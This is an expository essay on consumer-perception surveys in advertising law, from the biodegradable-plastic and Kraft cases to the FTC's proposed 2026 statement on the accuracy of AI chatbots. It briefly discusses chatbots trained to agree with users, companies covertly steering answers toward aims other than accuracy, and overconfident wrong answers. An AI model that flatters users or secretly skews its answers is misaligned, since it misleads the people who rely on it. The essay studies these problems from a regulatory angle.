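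4. **Then ask closed questions.** "Based on the advertisement, does the filter remove lead, does it not remove lead, or did you get no message about lead?" She includes a "don't know" option so that nobody has to guess, and asks about other substances so that lead doesn't stand out.
5. **Code the open answers.** Two people who don't know which version each respondent saw decide whether the answer contains the claim. They need a rule, written in advance, for vague answers such as "it takes out the bad stuff".
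6. **Subtract the control group's result.** The difference is the share of people who report the claim because of the pipe.

If 84 of the 200 people who saw the real advertisement report the lead claim (42%), and so do 36 of the 200 who saw the control (18%), the net share is 24 points. The 95% interval is

$$0.24 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{200} + \frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{200}} \approx 0.24 \pm 0.087$$

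or about 15 to 33 points. With only 50 people in each group, the same percentages would give an interval of about 7 to 41.

The 18% in the control group may think that every filter removes lead, or they may be guessing or inclined to agree with whatever a question suggests. Random assignment makes such people about equally common in both groups, so subtracting the control group's 18% removes them from the result. The remaining 24 points are a share of everyone surveyed, equal to 29% of the 82% who wouldn't have reported the claim anyway.

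Subtracting the control group's expectations is right when the dispute is about what the advertisement added, but it can hide the problem when the dispute is about what the company left unsaid. If the company knew that 18% of buyers assume any filter removes lead, and said nothing, those buyers' assumption is the evidence, so a researcher would need to report the control group's expectations instead of subtracting them.

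### The surveys in the biodegradable plastic case

ECM BioFilms sold an additive that was supposed to make plastic biodegrade faster. Manufacturers put the word "biodegradable" on bags, straws and bottles that contained it. The FTC complained that the word, without a stated time, implied that the plastic would break down completely within a reasonably short period. All the experts agreed that the plastic would not fully break down in a landfill within five years, so the remaining question was what people took the word to mean. The Sixth Circuit's *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2017) describes the two surveys that decided that question.

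The FTC's expert, Shane Frederick of Yale, used a Google tool that blocks a web page until the visitor answers a question or pays. He collected nearly 29,000 responses to 60 different questions, with one question per person. Some asked how long a plastic item labeled "biodegradable" would take to decompose, and others asked about the same item without the label. The last column below comes from the FTC's *Complaint Counsel's Supplemental Brief Responding to Issues Raised by the Commission*, which its lawyers filed in June 2015:

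| Share expecting full breakdown within five years | Without label | With label | Net share, FTC's recount | Net share, FTC lawyers' brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 13% | 44–49% | 31–36 points | 49–58 points |
| Food container | 16% | 44% | 28 points | 35 points |
| Bag | 21% | 41% | 20 points | 32 points |

The two sets of net shares differ because Frederick and the commissioners coded the answers differently. Frederick left out people who didn't give a number and a unit of time. The commissioners put them back and counted every unclear answer as "more than five years".

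For example, suppose 100 people answer each version and 60 in each group give a usable time. Suppose also that 30 people who saw the label say five years or less, compared with 10 in the group that didn't see it. The net share is then 33 points among usable answers (50% minus 17%) but 20 points among everyone (30% minus 10%).

A recount like this can raise the net share instead of lowering it. If only 30 people in the unlabeled group had given usable answers, including the same 10, the net share would rise from 17 points to 20. In the real survey, the recount lowered the net share for every item, so the FTC was right to call it conservative.

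ECM's own expert, David Stewart, surveyed 400 people by landline and asked them, among other things, how long something biodegradable would take to decompose or decay. By his count, 23% of the 400 answered five years or less. The commissioners counted 30% in the same answers, and Frederick counted 35%.

#### The attacks on the surveys, and the replies

The FTC's administrative law judge, who heard the case first, preferred Stewart's survey and gave Frederick's little weight. The law firm Kelley Drye's summary of the ruling, *Administrative Law Judge Rejects FTC's Claim That the Term "Biodegradable"*, lists his objections to Frederick's survey: the pop-up format, the single question, the coding, and the lack of proof that the sample represented the relevant audience. The commissioners reversed him on this claim, and the appeals court upheld their decision.

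The sampling objection is the most serious. If visitors were assigned questions at random, the comparison between labeled and unlabeled plastic is fair for those visitors. But the label may affect people who buy plastic bags differently, and a large sample, even 29,000 responses, doesn't rule that out. The FTC's lawyers would need some reason to think that both groups understand the word the same way.

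The pop-up format worries me less than it worried the judge.

Visitors who want to reach their web page may answer carelessly, but careless answers appear in both groups and usually shrink the difference between them. Asking each person only one question also prevents earlier questions from influencing the answer.

Lawyers also often attack surveys for leading questions. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, 2011), written for judges, includes a section on whether a survey's questions were clear, precise and unbiased. Diamond, Kugler and Druckman (2025) wrote the current edition. The usual defense is that both groups answered the same question, so any push toward "yes" cancels out. This works only if the push is equally strong in both groups. If a question about lead sends people back to the picture of the pipe for a clue, it will raise the share of "yes" answers more in the group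 that has a picture.

The control can also be weak. The FTC's lawyers compared an older survey's question about the longest a package labeled "biodegradable" *should* take to decompose with Frederick's question about how long an unlabeled plastic package *will* take. The shares answering five years or less differed by 48 percentage points, but the label may not account for all of that difference, because people may think that a package should decompose in a year and doubt that it will. The commissioners rejected the two older surveys that their lawyers had offered.

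Shahrasbi (2019) argues in *Consumers, Plastic, and What It Means To Be "Biodegradable"* that the FTC should have considered what people believed about plastic before they saw the label. Frederick's unlabeled questions largely answer this objection, since they show that 13% to 21% of respondents already expected plastic to break down within five years. The objection applies better to Stewart's survey, which had no control and didn't mention plastic, so some respondents may have been thinking of other things, such as banana peels.

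The court nevertheless held that Stewart's 23% was enough on its own, because an appeals court asks only whether a reasonable person could accept the FTC's evidence, not whether the survey was the best available. ECM had also praised Stewart's methods throughout its appeal, so it could not easily dispute his results.

The judge and the commissioners were partly testing different claims. The judge looked for an implied claim of complete breakdown within one year, the period in the FTC's guidance on environmental marketing, and found that none of Stewart's respondents had described it. That standard is hard to meet with an open question, because few people would volunteer every part of a legal definition. The commissioners asked about five years instead. Anyone who designs a copy test has to settle the exact claim first, because the same answers can support one version and not another.

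Finally, ECM argued that people who expected breakdown within five years were unreasonable, because almost nothing decomposes that fast in a landfill. The court disagreed, because a reasonable consumer can be wrong about the science and the law protects consumers from claims that exploit such mistakes.

### How large a share is enough

Courts and the FTC have accepted quite small shares:

| Case | Share of consumers | How the court or the FTC treated it |
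|---|---|---|
| Firestone (1973) | 10% or 15% | The court was unwilling to overturn a finding of deception |
| Novartis (1999) | 30–45% | More than a significant minority |
| Telebrands (2005) | 10.5–17.3% | Enough to conclude that the advertisements made the claims |
| ECM BioFilms (2017) | 20–36% net of control, and 23% with no control | Enough to support the FTC's finding |

A net share of 24 points for the water filter would probably be enough, and even the low end of its interval, 15 points, is within the range the FTC has accepted. But none of these cases set a minimum. The legal question is whether a reading is reasonable, and a survey is only part of the evidence. ECM, for example, had also told its customers that the plastic would fully biodegrade in nine months to five years.

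A fixed threshold would also make the result depend too much on who codes the answers. With a minimum of 25%, Stewart's survey would have supported ECM under his own count and counted against it under the other two counts.

Without a threshold, a company whose test shows that 12% of people take away a false claim can't know whether it is safe to run the advertisement. One FTC commissioner, Maureen Ohlhausen, partly dissented in the ECM case. Shahrasbi reports that she argued the FTC had never before relied on a significant minority alone, and that doing so made the older tests about the average listener and the typical buyer redundant.

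### Whether the claim matters to buyers

The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express, if the seller meant to imply it, or if it concerns health, safety or another central feature of the product. For other implied claims, it needs evidence of materiality, such as a reliable survey or a higher price for products with the advertised feature.

The two sides in the Kraft case cited different survey results. One was that 71% of people rated calcium as very or extremely important in their decision to buy the slices. The other was that only 1.7% said they would stop buying them if they learned how much calcium processing removes. Kraft argued that only the second result was about the false claim, since someone can care about calcium without caring whether a slice has 70% or 100% of the calcium in five ounces of milk.

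Kraft was right that the importance of a subject doesn't prove the importance of a particular claim about it. But its own question was too strict a test, because a buyer might keep buying the slices and still refuse to pay about 40% more for them than for imitation slices, which was the price difference. A better test would show some people the true calcium content and others the implied one, then ask both groups to choose between brands at real prices.

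The FTC also had evidence from Kraft's own conduct. A television network, Kraft's advertising agency and a consumer group all raised concerns, but a Kraft executive recommended keeping the wording because sales were growing. The court thought it reasonable to infer that Kraft believed the claim helped sell cheese.

### Puffery

Sellers can exaggerate if ordinary consumers won't take the exaggeration seriously. Lawyers call this puffery. The FTC also generally doesn't challenge subjective claims about taste or appearance, or honest opinions if consumers understand their source and limits.

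Colorful language isn't always puffery, though. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle". The FTC accepted that people use "miracle" loosely, but found that the phrase, combined with the company's other exaggerated claims, would help convince buyers that the antenna was better than others.

Since puffery depends on how people react, a copy test can help identify it. If the filter's slogan were "Water that changes everything", a researcher could compare it with a plain brand name to see whether more people concluded that the filter removes lead. A net share near zero would support the company's puffery defense. The same issue arises in the dispute over the FTC's proposed 2026 statement on AI. Sayyed (2026) argues in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that much of the marketing the statement quotes is puffery.

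### When a disclosure corrects a false impression

A true statement elsewhere in an advertisement doesn't necessarily correct a misleading one. People may read only the headline, and the FTC assumes that many don't read the fine print. A correction on the label or at the point of sale may also come too late, because the false claim has already attracted the customer.

How prominent a disclosure must be depends on what it has to correct. The appliance maker Litton advertised a survey of independent service technicians, but disclosed in fine print that the survey covered only agencies Litton had authorized. The FTC found fine print inadequate for this fact because it undercut the headline, but accepted fine print for a minor detail, that the technicians serviced Litton and one other brand. In a contest case, the text did correct a misleading headline, because nobody could enter without reading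 the text.

Kraft eventually added a line stating that a slice has 70% of the calcium of five ounces of milk. The line was accurate and specific, but the judge who first heard the case found it confusing and too inconspicuous to change the overall impression.

After 2012, ECM added a disclosure that its plastic would biodegrade "in some period greater than a year". The FTC found that this wording made people think of one year and suggested that the plastic would not take much longer than that. In Frederick's survey, 54% of people who gave a time after seeing such wording expected the plastic to biodegrade in less than five years.

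ECM later proposed to state that no scientific test establishes how fast the product completely biodegrades. The Sixth Circuit agreed with the FTC that this was too vague, because it didn't correct people's false beliefs about the speed and extent of the breakdown. The standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is vague in the same way.

A researcher can test a disclosure by adding a third group to the copy test. Suppose another 200 people see the filter advertisement with the line "Does not remove lead" under the picture, and 21% of them still report the lead claim. The net share falls from 24 points to 3. But the interval around that estimate runs from about −5 to 11 points, so the company would need a larger sample to rule out 10%, the share the Firestone court was prepared to accept as deception.

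## What chatbot users are said to expect, and a survey that could test it

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement about companies that may be manipulating their AI systems "contrary to reasonable consumer expectations for objectivity and accuracy" (FTC, 2026). The FTC cited no surveys to show what AI companies' customers expect, although it had surveys from both sides when it decided what people took "biodegradable" to mean. The commissioners approved the draft 2-0 and gave the public until July 31 to comment. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. Even a final version would create no new legal duties, because the FTC uses policy statements only to explain how it intends to apply existing law.

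### The promise and the expectation

The law firm Steptoe sets out the FTC's argument in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. It has four steps:

1. AI companies have told people, in words and by implication, that their systems produce the best answers the technology allows.
2. People have come to trust AI systems with schoolwork, health, money and relationships. They reasonably expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise.
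3. A company that deliberately steers answers toward some other aim, without saying so, is probably deceiving them.
4. The company's motive is no excuse, even if it was trying to comply with a state law.

The last step is the reason for the proposal. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to address state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". The FTC's main example is a Colorado law against discriminatory AI decisions. But the claim about what consumers expect would matter even if Colorado repealed its law.

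As evidence of the promise, the FTC quotes marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude chatbot) and xAI (which makes Grok), including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), xAI calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". None of these lines gives an error rate. The evidence that companies secretly distort facts is even weaker. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, points out that it rests mainly on one news story about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

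The expectation the FTC describes is about what a chatbot aims to do, which is different from a belief about its reliability. Someone may think a chatbot tries to give honest answers but still gets 30 out of 100 tax questions wrong. Someone else may think it gets 95 right and that the company has slanted the other five. A poll on accuracy would count the second person as more confident, although only she suspects the problem that worries the FTC.

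The FTC doesn't treat hallucinations as deceptive if they come from the limits of the technology. However, Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that a company may still break the law by misrepresenting how likely or how frequent they are. This exception makes users' beliefs about reliability relevant. If a home page leads people to expect 3 errors in 100 answers and the chatbot makes 15, the FTC could bring a case without showing that anyone steered the chatbot's answers.

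A company may also steer openly. The FTC would accept a clear disclosure of the chatbot's other aims, but not one that the company buries in its terms of service or shows once and then contradicts in its marketing. The further the aims are from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

The FTC's main statistic about consumers is that they accept AI answers "without conducting any further fact checking over 90% of the time". Sayyed traces this to a March 2026 Forbes column headlined "Anthropic: 91% of Users Do Not Fact-Check AI". The column's figure almost certainly comes from Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index*, which looked for 11 user behaviors in 9,830 conversations with Claude. One of them, "checks facts and claims that matter", appeared in 8.7% of the conversations and was absent from the other 91.3%.

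The unit changed twice before the figure reached the FTC. Anthropic counted conversations, the headline referred to users, and the FTC's wording suggests individual answers. Suppose 100 people each have ten conversations containing ten answers each, and each person checks one answer. Then 90% of conversations contain no check, 99% of answers go unchecked, and every user checks facts.

The count also leaves out checks people make elsewhere, such as on the tax agency's website. About two-thirds of participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment visited an ordinary website at least once. The rate in daily life is probably lower, but it can't be measured from chat records.

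Many conversations also contain nothing worth checking. If only 40% of the 9,830 included a factual claim that mattered, the 8.7% in which users checked facts would be about 22% of those. And people can doubt an answer without checking a fact. In 15.8% of conversations, users questioned reasoning that didn't hold up, and in 20.3% they noticed that Claude might be missing context. Depending on how much these overlap, between 20% and 45% of conversations contained at least one of the three behaviors. The 28.7% that Biswas and Lin found for checks and challenges together falls within that range, although they counted replies rather than conversations.

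Another Anthropic finding looks more helpful to the FTC. The *AI Fluency Index* reports that users were 3.7 points less likely to check facts in conversations where Claude produced an "artifact", a finished product such as a document or an app. A polished product may make people less careful. But Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* warns that these results are correlations, and a person who receives an app can test it by running it, which wouldn't appear in the conversation.

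Even a perfect count of the answers people leave unchecked wouldn't establish what they expect. Sayyed argues that such a count may show that people rely on chatbots, but that this reliance is just as consistent with expecting a chatbot to balance accuracy against safety, tone and the law. It is also consistent with expecting many errors in answers that don't matter much.

### Expectations without a survey

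Sayyed mainly objects that the FTC has skipped the evidence its own rules require. The agency can infer an implied claim from an advertisement alone only when the claim is reasonably clear. Here it found the same promise in slogans from several companies, though Sayyed considers many of those slogans puffery. He wants copy tests, surveys or consumer testimony for each company and each message.

The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation go further in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). They argue that the slogans contradict the FTC, because "truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure" are different promises and customers choose between them. This argument is only partly convincing, because two companies can promise different things and still both imply that they aren't secretly falsifying answers. But the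 word "safe" does indicate to customers that accuracy isn't Claude's only aim.

The best defense of the FTC is that it doesn't always need a survey. It presumes some expectations about used cars, and it could just as easily presume that people don't expect a chatbot to change historical facts on purpose. It would also have to prove its case against a particular company before it could punish anyone.

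That reply works for little beyond the most extreme example. The FTC accepts that AI systems usually pursue several aims at once and that users often expect this. It exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity, and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Yet, as Sayyed says, a safety refusal that a company hasn't disclosed also keeps users from getting what they asked for. Users may well expect the refusal and object to the political slant, but the FTC has no data on whether they do.

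The proposal's examples also leave out a more likely source of error, which is training chatbots to agree with users. When a simulated user pushed for a wrong answer in Naveed and Fain's tests, an ordinary chatbot ended with the right answer less often than one told to put accuracy first. A company that trained its chatbot to agree with people because agreeable chatbots keep subscribers would be putting another aim ahead of accuracy. Every example Sayyed lists from the proposal concerns equity, discrimination or left-wing politics. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly accuses the FTC of exaggerating some of the companies' promises and minimizing others.

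Sayyed's argument from competition is weaker. The FTC has said it will look closely before acting against products that are cheap, often bought and easy to evaluate, because sellers who mislead people lose their repeat customers. Chatbots are cheap and people use them often, but their answers are not easy to evaluate. Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sayyed concedes that how easy the answers are to evaluate varies.

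### What "accuracy" can mean

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also doubt that the concept of accuracy applies to language models. They argue that it makes sense for a program that diagnoses disease from labeled scans but becomes "incoherent" for a model that can answer anything in countless ways. They compare asking whether a language model is accurate to asking whether a search engine's algorithm is accurate.

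In *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), for example, the law firm ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT's third choice was Einstein, while Claude and Google's Gemini chose Henry Ford. The question has no objectively correct answer that could be used to decide which list is best.

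But an answer key can show whether a chatbot gives the right starting dose for a drug, and the three groups accept that individual facts in a reply can be right or wrong. The share of right answers on a stated set of questions is a valid measure, even if no single number describes the whole model.

The FTC also doesn't need a perfect answer for comparison. Its test, which ZwillGen quotes, is whether a company deliberately made answers worse to serve some other aim. An investigator could put 100 factual questions to a model with and without a suspect instruction. If the model got 90 right without the instruction and 80 with it, the instruction made it miss ten more. This is harder when the company has trained the aim into the model, since there is no instruction to remove. The comparison also can't help with the case of the influential Americans.

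Correcting for bias can also make a system more accurate. ZwillGen points to early facial recognition systems, which worked less well on people other than white men because developers had trained them mostly on white men's faces. Better training data and deliberate adjustment improved them. Users whose faces the systems kept misreading would probably have seen these changes as fixes, though the FTC's proposal treats equity as competing with accuracy.

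ZwillGen's most difficult point for the FTC is about the line between steering and honest error. Developers have to decide how sure a model must be before it answers. Here are invented results for one model at two settings:

| Setting | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every question | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Answers only when fairly sure | 65 | 5 | 30 |

At the first setting, 15 of the 20 errors could be avoided, but 15 right answers would be lost too. Those 15 errors come from both the limits of the technology and the company's choice of setting. The company may have thought its users preferred more answers, or it may have found that people who keep reading "I don't know" cancel their subscriptions. The FTC can't tell these cases apart without asking why the company chose the setting, even though it says motive doesn't matter.

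A regulator can avoid the problem by judging what the company told people. Either setting is lawful if the company describes it honestly, and a company that chose the first shouldn't suggest that its chatbot is rarely wrong. Judging the company's statements also reduces the constitutional difficulty. The three groups compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth and then deciding which articles fall short. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. That answer is much stronger for a claim about error rates than for a dispute about whether a reply is ideological.

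### Cases about specific claims

Earlier FTC actions on AI mostly concerned what a company said its product could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). Workado, for example, advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC's complaint cited testing that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. The company agreed to an order, finalized in August 2025, that requires it to have evidence for such claims.

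That case didn't require a survey because the claim stated an explicit number. It also didn't require a general definition of accuracy, since the claim was only about whether an AI had written a passage. The FTC's cases against DoNotPay, which said its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and Evolv, which sold AI weapons screening, were also about specific capabilities. ZwillGen wants the FTC to keep to this approach and ask what a company claims and whether it can support the claim.

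In 2025 the National Advertising Division, an advertising industry self-regulatory body, reviewed Microsoft's claim that 67% to 75% of users, depending on how long they had used its Copilot assistant, say they are more productive. It decided that Microsoft's study showed that people felt more productive but not that they were, and recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. A chatbot company that advertised "nine in ten users find our answers accurate" would have the same problem, because a survey can establish what users believe, but measuring accuracy requires grading the answers.

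The reviewers also worried that, because Microsoft called several products Copilot, people who saw a claim about one might not realize that another worked differently. Similar confusion could arise with ChatGPT when free users and subscribers get different models under the same name.

Chatbot companies often make claims that are more specific than a slogan but less specific than Workado's 98%. OpenAI's report that a new model made roughly 60% fewer factual errors is an express claim, and a tester could check it. But the error rate could have fallen from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%, and a reader who doesn't know the starting rate has to guess. If OpenAI put the claim in an advertisement, only a survey could show what error rate people took from it.

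### A copy test for a chatbot

Suppose a company's home page promises "expert answers you can rely on", and its chatbot gets 15 of 100 ordinary tax questions wrong. A researcher wants to know what the page leads people to expect.

She starts by writing down two claims to test, because the answers to one can't prove the other. The claim about the rate is that the chatbot makes no more than five errors in 100 tax questions. The claim about its aims is that the company hasn't told it to put anything ahead of a correct answer. Then she shows each person one message or its control:

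| Message | Control |
|---|---|
| The slogan, with the chatbot's name and logo | The name and logo alone |
| The home page | The same page without the sentences about expertise or reliability |
| A sample conversation from the company's advertising | The same screen with the question typed in and no answer yet |

The sample conversation may be the most persuasive of the three, even though it states no claim. The company picked a question that its chatbot answers well, and research on human generalization suggests that people will generalize from that answer to other questions. The researcher should therefore ask about tasks that the sample doesn't show. If seeing an excellent answer about a recipe lowers the number of errors people expect in tax answers, the advertisement has made an implied claim about the chatbot's tax answers too.

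The survey goes in this order:

1. Ask how often people use chatbots, which ones and for what. Assign them to a message or a control at random within each level of use, so that every group has the same mix.
2. After they have seen the message, ask an open question: "What, if anything, does this tell you about the chatbot's answers?"
3. Show five sample questions for each of several tasks, such as recipes, tax deadlines, drug doses and arithmetic. Ask, "Out of 100 questions like these, how many answers would contain a factual error?" Include "don't know".
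4. List some aims in random order and ask which ones people would expect a company to build in without telling them. The list could include refusing to help make a weapon, agreeing with the user, favoring the products of a company that pays, reducing discrimination, and changing historical facts to correct an injustice.
5. Ask about errors they have noticed in the past. This comes last because it would put errors on everyone's mind.

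In the same week, she asks the chatbot many questions of each type and grades the answers. She has to count errors per answer, as the survey does, not per claim, or the two numbers won't be comparable.

The fourth question would give the FTC the evidence it lacks. If 80% of people expect a chatbot to refuse to help with weapons and 5% expect it to alter history, the FTC has good grounds for exempting the refusals and pursuing the alterations. If only 10% expect a chatbot to flatter them, an undisclosed habit of agreeing with users should be on the FTC's list too.

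The results for the rate need some care. Here are invented averages for the home page, on tax questions:

| Expected errors in 100 | Control page | Real page | Effect of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have never used a chatbot | 25 | 14 | −11 |
| Weekly users | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| Actual errors | 15 | 15 | |

The page's claims have a large effect on people who have never used a chatbot, moving them from much too pessimistic to nearly right. Weekly users are too optimistic, but the page accounts for only one point of their overestimate. A lawyer who looked only at the page's effect would conclude that it misleads new customers, and one who looked only at final beliefs would blame it for optimism that regular users already had. To show that the page deceives people about the rate, the researcher must find that it moves their estimates past the true figure.

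Averages can hide such people. Suppose 38% of the 400 people who saw the real page expect five errors or fewer, compared with 20% of the 400 in the control group. The net share is 18 points, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 24. Similar shares have been enough in other advertising cases, even if the average person who saw the page is almost exactly right. The researcher must choose the cutoff of five before she sees the data. Otherwise, she could pick whichever cutoff gives the answer she wants.

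She also needs to know whether the difference matters to buyers. She could tell one new group that the chatbot makes 5 errors in 100 tax answers and another that it makes 15, then ask each to choose between a subscription to it and rival products at real prices. If the two groups make similar choices, the false impression may not be material.

Testing a disclosure requires a separate group that sees the real page with an added line. The line could be "AI can make mistakes" or "In our tests, 15 of 100 answers to tax questions contained an error." The second is the kind of factual statement the government can most easily require, because the Supreme Court has allowed it to compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures. The second is also more likely to change people's estimates, since it gives them a number.

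Finally, she asks the same people again after six weeks of use. Because she assigned the pages at random, any remaining difference between the groups comes from the page. Among people who had never used a chatbot, the gap of 11 might shrink to 3 as they see real answers. That wouldn't necessarily excuse the company, because the correction may come too late for someone who signed up in March to do her taxes and filed them by April.

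### Where a chatbot differs from a cheese slice

People who saw Kraft's advertisements couldn't taste how much calcium a slice contained, so most of what they believed about it came from Kraft or someone else. Chatbot users form many of their beliefs by using the product. In the invented results above, the page lowers expected errors by six points if half of the audience are weekly users, but by only three if 80% are. If the share of weekly users grew that much over a few years, the same page would look half as misleading because its audience had changed.

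However, the FTC's theory relies on both what a page adds and the idea that a problem-solving tool comes with an implied promise to solve problems, whatever the advertisements claim. To test that idea, the researcher should report the control group's expectations, including those formed through use, instead of subtracting them. No survey can settle whether a company is legally responsible for a belief that its customers formed by watching its chatbot succeed.

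Unlike a cheese slice, a chatbot also keeps sending messages after the sale. It can write "I am sure" above a wrong dose, and people tend to believe it. If these replies count as statements by the company, a copy test of the home page misses nearly all of them.

To include them, the researcher would have to sample answers as well as people, and this makes the survey less precise than it looks. Suppose she shows 100 answers to ten people each. If a fifth of the variation in their confidence comes from which answer they saw, the effective number of judgments is

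$$\frac{1000}{1 + (10-1)\times 0.2} \approx 357$$

She would learn more about the chatbot's replies in general by showing 1,000 different answers to one person each. She would also need controls, such as the same answers with the expressions of certainty removed.

Users also don't all receive the same product. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, and people ask it different things. Suppose it makes 3 errors per 100 recipe questions and 25 per 100 questions about a particular tax. Someone who asks nine recipe questions for every tax question will see about 5 errors in 100 answers, while someone who asks four tax questions for every recipe question will see about 21. Both may read the same home page and expect 5. That is about right for the first person but far too low for the second, so a court would have to decide whose questions to use. The survey can help by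 recording what people ask, but the answer may differ for a tax preparer and a cook.

Another problem is that by the time a judge reads a survey about a chatbot, the company may have changed the model many times, and it can truthfully say that the error rate in the complaint no longer applies. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week. The appeals court ruled against Kraft five years after the advertisements ended, but the contents of a cheese slice had changed little by then.

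An old model's error rate still matters in a case about people who relied on that model, but someone has to have measured it. The FTC could ask companies to keep dated copies of their advertising and of the test results for each model they sell. But it can't ensure that people who have never seen the next model will still be available to survey later. The survey is therefore best done while the advertisement is running, either by the company before anyone complains or by the FTC before it has a case.

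## Turning measured expectations into a standard

Even a well-timed survey only measures what people expect. An expectation standard is a rule for what a company must do when its product or marketing doesn't match what the evidence shows users expect. Regulators and courts have tried versions of this standard on green labels, driver-assistance systems and dangerous products, and a Georgia court came close to it in a case about ChatGPT.

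### How the FTC turned a survey into guidance

The best model is probably the Green Guides, the FTC's advice to companies on environmental advertising. For each common claim, the Guides explain how reasonable consumers are likely to understand it, what evidence a company needs to support it, and how to word it so that it doesn't mislead.

The FTC revised the Guides in 2012, based partly on its own research. According to the FTC's *Statement of Basis and Purpose*, 3,777 people answered questions in the summer of 2009 about claims such as "green" and "eco-friendly" on wrapping paper, a laundry basket and kitchen flooring. About 52% took an unqualified claim to mean that the product had a broad range of environmental benefits, and 27% took it to mean that the product had no negative impact at all. The FTC advised companies not to make these claims without qualification, because hardly any product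 can live up to them. The FTC offered far less evidence for its 2026 statement on AI.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, objected that people saw these benefits only because the questionnaire listed six of them. The study used the phrase "new and improved" as a control, but the foundation argued that anyone who recognizes the six benefits as environmental will match them with the word "green", whatever they would have thought in a shop. This criticism is fair, because the list may have influenced the "green" group more than the control group. But the foundation was guessing when it claimed that almost nobody would have mentioned the benefits unprompted.

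The survey result works as a default assumption that better evidence can override. The Guides are not law, and the FTC still has to prove deception in each case. A company may show that its own customers understand a claim differently. For chatbots, a default might be that people who read "expert answers you can rely on" expect no more than 5 errors in 100 tax questions.

The FTC could write general advice because people read the claims in much the same way on all three products. But a chatbot's error rate varies so much between tasks that a regulator would need a separate default for each task.

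### What drivers infer from "Autopilot"

Tesla's Autopilot helps with steering and speed, but the driver has to supervise it. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers about what they thought was safe to do while such a system was running. Each driver heard two of five system names, chosen at random. Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* reports that 48% thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with 33% for "ProPilot Assist" and 21% for "Traffic Jam Assist".

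The other names act as controls. With about 800 answers for each name, the 15-point gap between "Autopilot" and "ProPilot Assist" has a margin of error of roughly 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Tesla told Digital Trends that the sample didn't represent Tesla owners or people who had used Autopilot. It had paid for a survey of owners in 2016, after German regulators called the name Autopilot misleading. Fortune (2016) reported that the vast majority of the 675 German owners surveyed understood that the driver is expected to keep control at all times, and Tesla put the figure at 98%.

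Owners may well know more than other drivers, but Tesla's question was about what the company expects of them. Futurism describes a later survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Both results can be true, because a driver can know what Tesla expects and still think the car doesn't need her. A chatbot company could get a similarly reassuring result by asking users whether they know that AI can make mistakes.

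These differences mattered when the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising. According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, the judge considered both Tesla's marketing and surveys of people who had seen it. The judge found that the name "Full Self-Driving" was plainly false, and that "Autopilot" was ambiguous but could lead a reasonable person to think the system didn't require constant attention. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* (2026) reports that in Tesla's own poll, roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names.

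The DMV adopted the judge's findings in December 2025 and gave Tesla 60 days to act. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The decision restricted what Tesla could say and didn't require its cars to drive better. Tesla has sued to overturn it, arguing that the DMV never proved consumers were confused.

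In 2025 a federal judge let buyers suing Tesla over its self-driving software proceed as a group. The judge reasoned that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on the software would have read Tesla's description of it (Tushnet, 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*). An appeals court reversed that decision in October 2026, finding no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*).

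Chatbot subscribers could face the same difficulty, since someone who signs up through a phone app may never see the home page that a survey tested. The FTC has less to prove because it can find an advertisement deceptive without showing that the ad fooled anyone.

### What an ordinary consumer expects of a product

Product liability law uses expectations to judge the product itself. Under a 1965 American Law Institute formula, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a design is defective if either the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or the design's risks outweigh its benefits.

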